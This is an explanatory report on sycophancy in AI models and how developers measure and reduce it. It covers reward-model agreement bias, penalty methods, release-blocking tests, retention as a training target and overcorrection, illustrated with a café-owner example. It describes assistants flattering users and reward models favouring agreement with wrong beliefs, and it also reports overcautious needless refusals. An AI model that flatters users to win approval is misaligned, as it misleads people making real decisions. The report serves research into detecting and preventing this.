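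Small gains can also add up across releases. If each of five releases beats its predecessor 60% of the time, then under the Bradley-Terry model the fifth beats the starting version 88% of the time. Flattery could account for part of every gain without any release triggering the warning. Also comparing each candidate with a much older version would make this drift easier to see.

Nie and colleagues also track stylistic features such as emoji, answer length and stock phrases. They compare how often each feature occurs in preferred and rejected answers, then check whether it becomes more common after each stage of training. They found "OMG" in 4.1% of answers and "mind blown" in 3.2%. A program that removed or reduced such phrases in the training data cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

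Counting phrases can detect flattery that uses set wording. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes this from a deeper form, in which a model builds arguments that fit the user's beliefs and leaves out evidence against them. An assistant could stop writing "you're right that" and still give a user only the reasons to open a café. Detecting this requires a reader, or a test that checks whether the answer mentions known facts that a good answer should include.

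### Removing agreement bias from reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured agreement bias in five reward models. They took questions that each model got right without a user's opinion, then added a user's suggested answer. Ideally, a model would always side with the user when the suggestion was right and never when it was wrong.

| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
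|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove several biases from inside the models. For length, they averaged the model's internal representations of long correct answers and of short ones, then took the difference, which gave a direction that roughly represents length. They removed the part of each answer's representation that lay along this direction before the model calculated the reward. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

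The same method reduced the reward models' bias against uncertainty. Before the correction, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an admission of doubt. This bias matters for the café, where an honest adviser would often have to say she isn't sure.

For agreement, however, Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce support for users who were wrong without also reducing support for users who were right or causing another problem. They attribute this to agreement overlapping with useful information inside the model, so that no single direction represents only the unwanted part.

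Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making such agreement more common. In the notation used earlier, it is

β × ln(average of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for correcting answers),

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example with a β of 0.1, training made the answers that called the café owner a born entrepreneur take over almost completely. If her plan is unsound, a penalty of 0.60 would bring approval back to its original 50%.

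But the penalty is the same for every approving answer, so it wouldn't change which of them scores highest. Answers calling her a born entrepreneur would grow from 5% of the approving answers to more than 99%. The assistant would approve as often as it did before training, but it would flatter her far more.

The penalty also requires a program that reliably detects agreement and a way to identify false beliefs, so that it doesn't penalize agreement with users who are right. Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, where a simpler agreement penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among finished answers.

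*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the reward into parts. One part penalises a model for changing a correct answer under social pressure when the evidence is the same. Another penalises it for failing to respond when the evidence changes, so that it doesn't simply learn to be stubborn. The paper reports that such training can reduce sycophancy towards claims of authority, but calls the work a controlled case study and doesn't claim a general cure.

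Two further methods train the reward model to ignore the bias from the start. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested its method on flattering but wrong answers and found that a standard reward model was generally less accurate than one trained with the method. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) found that a standard model was highly sensitive to changes in how often agreement and correctness went together. Its researchers had added the sycophancy to the data, so they could compare the results with a model trained on clean data, which a developer who has only thumbs-up ratings cannot do.

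### Letting behaviour tests block a release

Until the GPT-4o update, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In May 2025, after withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes run an early trial with volunteers, and publish known limitations with each update.

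These commitments address the decision that went wrong in April, when OpenAI put users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts. But they don't set a level of sycophancy that would stop a launch. A lower score in a later system card, the safety report that accompanies a major model, would show only that the model did better on that test. To know whether OpenAI would have held back a worse model, outsiders would need to see the level that blocks a launch and examples of launches the company had stopped.

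Meta's publications from 2026 don't allow a direct comparison. Nie and colleagues list the 11 most significant measures of answers they monitored, and none is sycophancy. Some could improve as a character became more agreeable. The share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over 15 versions, which they count as an improvement in quality. That may be right for entertainment, but the same rise in an assistant that gives business advice would need an explanation.

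A sycophancy test also has to stay out of the training data. If the developer trains on the test's flawed café plans, the assistant may learn to find the faults in those plans but still approve other flawed ones. The developer can withhold some cases from training and write new ones for each release.

Testers' impressions are harder to use because they are vague. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and testers report that something feels off in 80% of the sycophantic updates and 20% of the others. Then only 31% of the updates they flag are sycophantic, so blocking every flagged update would mostly block good ones. But the reports are still a useful warning. The sensible response is to delay the launch, ask the testers for examples and use those to build a specific test.

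### Would long-term satisfaction be a better target?

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Han and colleagues also name retention, engagement and trust as possible future targets. The idea is that users become less satisfied with flattery over time. A café owner who loses her savings is unlikely to stay grateful for the encouragement, and people in Liang and colleagues' study lowered their ratings once they knew the outcome.

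But those participants had learned whether the product met their needs, which people don't learn simply by waiting. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants still found a sycophantic assistant more helpful after three weeks, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people more willing to return. A developer who rewards return visits might therefore encourage the same flattery as one who rewards thumbs-up ratings.

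People can return because an assistant is valuable or because they have come to depend on it. The café owner may use it every day because it writes good menus, or because she no longer trusts herself to answer a supplier without it. Both reasons look the same in a retention figure. To tell them apart, a developer could randomly give users a more candid or a more agreeable version for three months, then ask users which decisions they regretted and test how well they managed similar tasks alone. If users of the candid version returned less often but made better decisions, training on retention would wrongly favour the agreeable version.

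Retention is also hard to turn into a reward. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict from a model's answers. A user may read 200 answers in a month and then return or not, and the developer has little idea which answers mattered. Developers could ask users about their long-term satisfaction more directly in a survey, but it would miss many of the people who had already left.

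### The cost of correcting too far

Attempts to remove a bias can create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data meant to remove a bias towards long answers, penalised them. The models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) treats both excessive scepticism and sycophancy as failures. It also describes an "ambiguity paralysis" that can make larger safety-tuned models worse at some questions about cause and effect.

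Under cautious safety training, needless refusals by Meta's characters rose above 30% in Nie and colleagues' internal tests of versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% in later versions. The team could correct the problem because it was measuring refusals. A developer who measures only sycophancy could miss a rise in needless disagreement.

An invented example shows why the approval rates for sound and unsound plans both need measuring. Of every 100 café plans, 80 are sound. Before training against sycophancy, an assistant approves 90% of the sound plans and 60% of the unsound ones. Afterward, it approves 60% of the sound plans and 20% of the unsound ones.

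| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans wrongly questioned | 8 | 32 |
| Unsound plans wrongly approved | 12 | 4 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 36 |

The new assistant makes more mistakes but approves fewer bad plans. It does less harm overall only if wrongly approving a plan is more than three times as harmful as wrongly questioning one. That may well be true for a lease, but not for the colour of the café's walls, where needless questions would just be tiresome.

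An assistant can be candid without being cold, because a developer can ask for a warm tone while keeping the judgement unchanged. Deciding when to give users what they ask for is harder. OpenAI planned to let people choose among several personalities, which respects differences that a single default can't. A user who has already signed a lease can reasonably ask for encouragement rather than another review of the risks, but the assistant should still add up her costs the same way.

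### A worked release decision

A developer is deciding whether to release a new version of the assistant. The invented results below come from an A/B test with 12,300 ratings for each version, a factual test without user opinions, and 1,000 business plans that the team never used in training. In each plan, the owner says she is keen to go ahead.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 80% | 83% |
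| Factual accuracy | 71% | 71% |
| Unsound plans approved (of 500) | 60 | 90 |
| Sound plans wrongly questioned (of 500) | 50 | 45 |

The rise in satisfaction, which has a margin of error of about one percentage point, is probably not due to chance. The share of unsound plans approved rose by 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10. The small improvement on sound plans could easily be due to chance. Accuracy stayed flat, but this is little reassurance because a factual test that doesn't include users' opinions can miss sycophancy, as happened with Naveed and Fain's personas.

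Given these results, the developer should hold the release, because either better answers or more flattery could have raised satisfaction. The developer needs little further evidence to hold it, but experts should read the 90 approvals without knowing which version produced each one. If many are kind replies that still mention the fault, the problem is smaller than the automatic grader's results indicated.

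To release the new version anyway, the developer would need to confirm that finding on a fresh set of plans. It would also need follow-up ratings showing that people who acted on the new version's advice did at least as well as users of the current version. More thumbs-up ratings wouldn't help, since users are already known to like the new version.

To try to keep the gain in satisfaction, the team can retrain the new version without the thumbs reward and change nothing else. If approval of unsound plans falls back to 12% and satisfaction stays at 83%, the reward caused the harm and something else raised satisfaction, so the retrained version is a good candidate. If both fall, at least part of the gain probably depended on the reward that increased flattery. If neither falls, the team has to look at its other changes.

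For a limited release, the developer would need evidence that the problem is confined to certain uses. For instance, the new version might be safe for menus and reviews if tests on those tasks showed no increase in sycophancy. The developer would also need to reliably send questions about money to the current version, including when the café owner asks for help with a menu and mentions halfway through that she is about to sign the lease.
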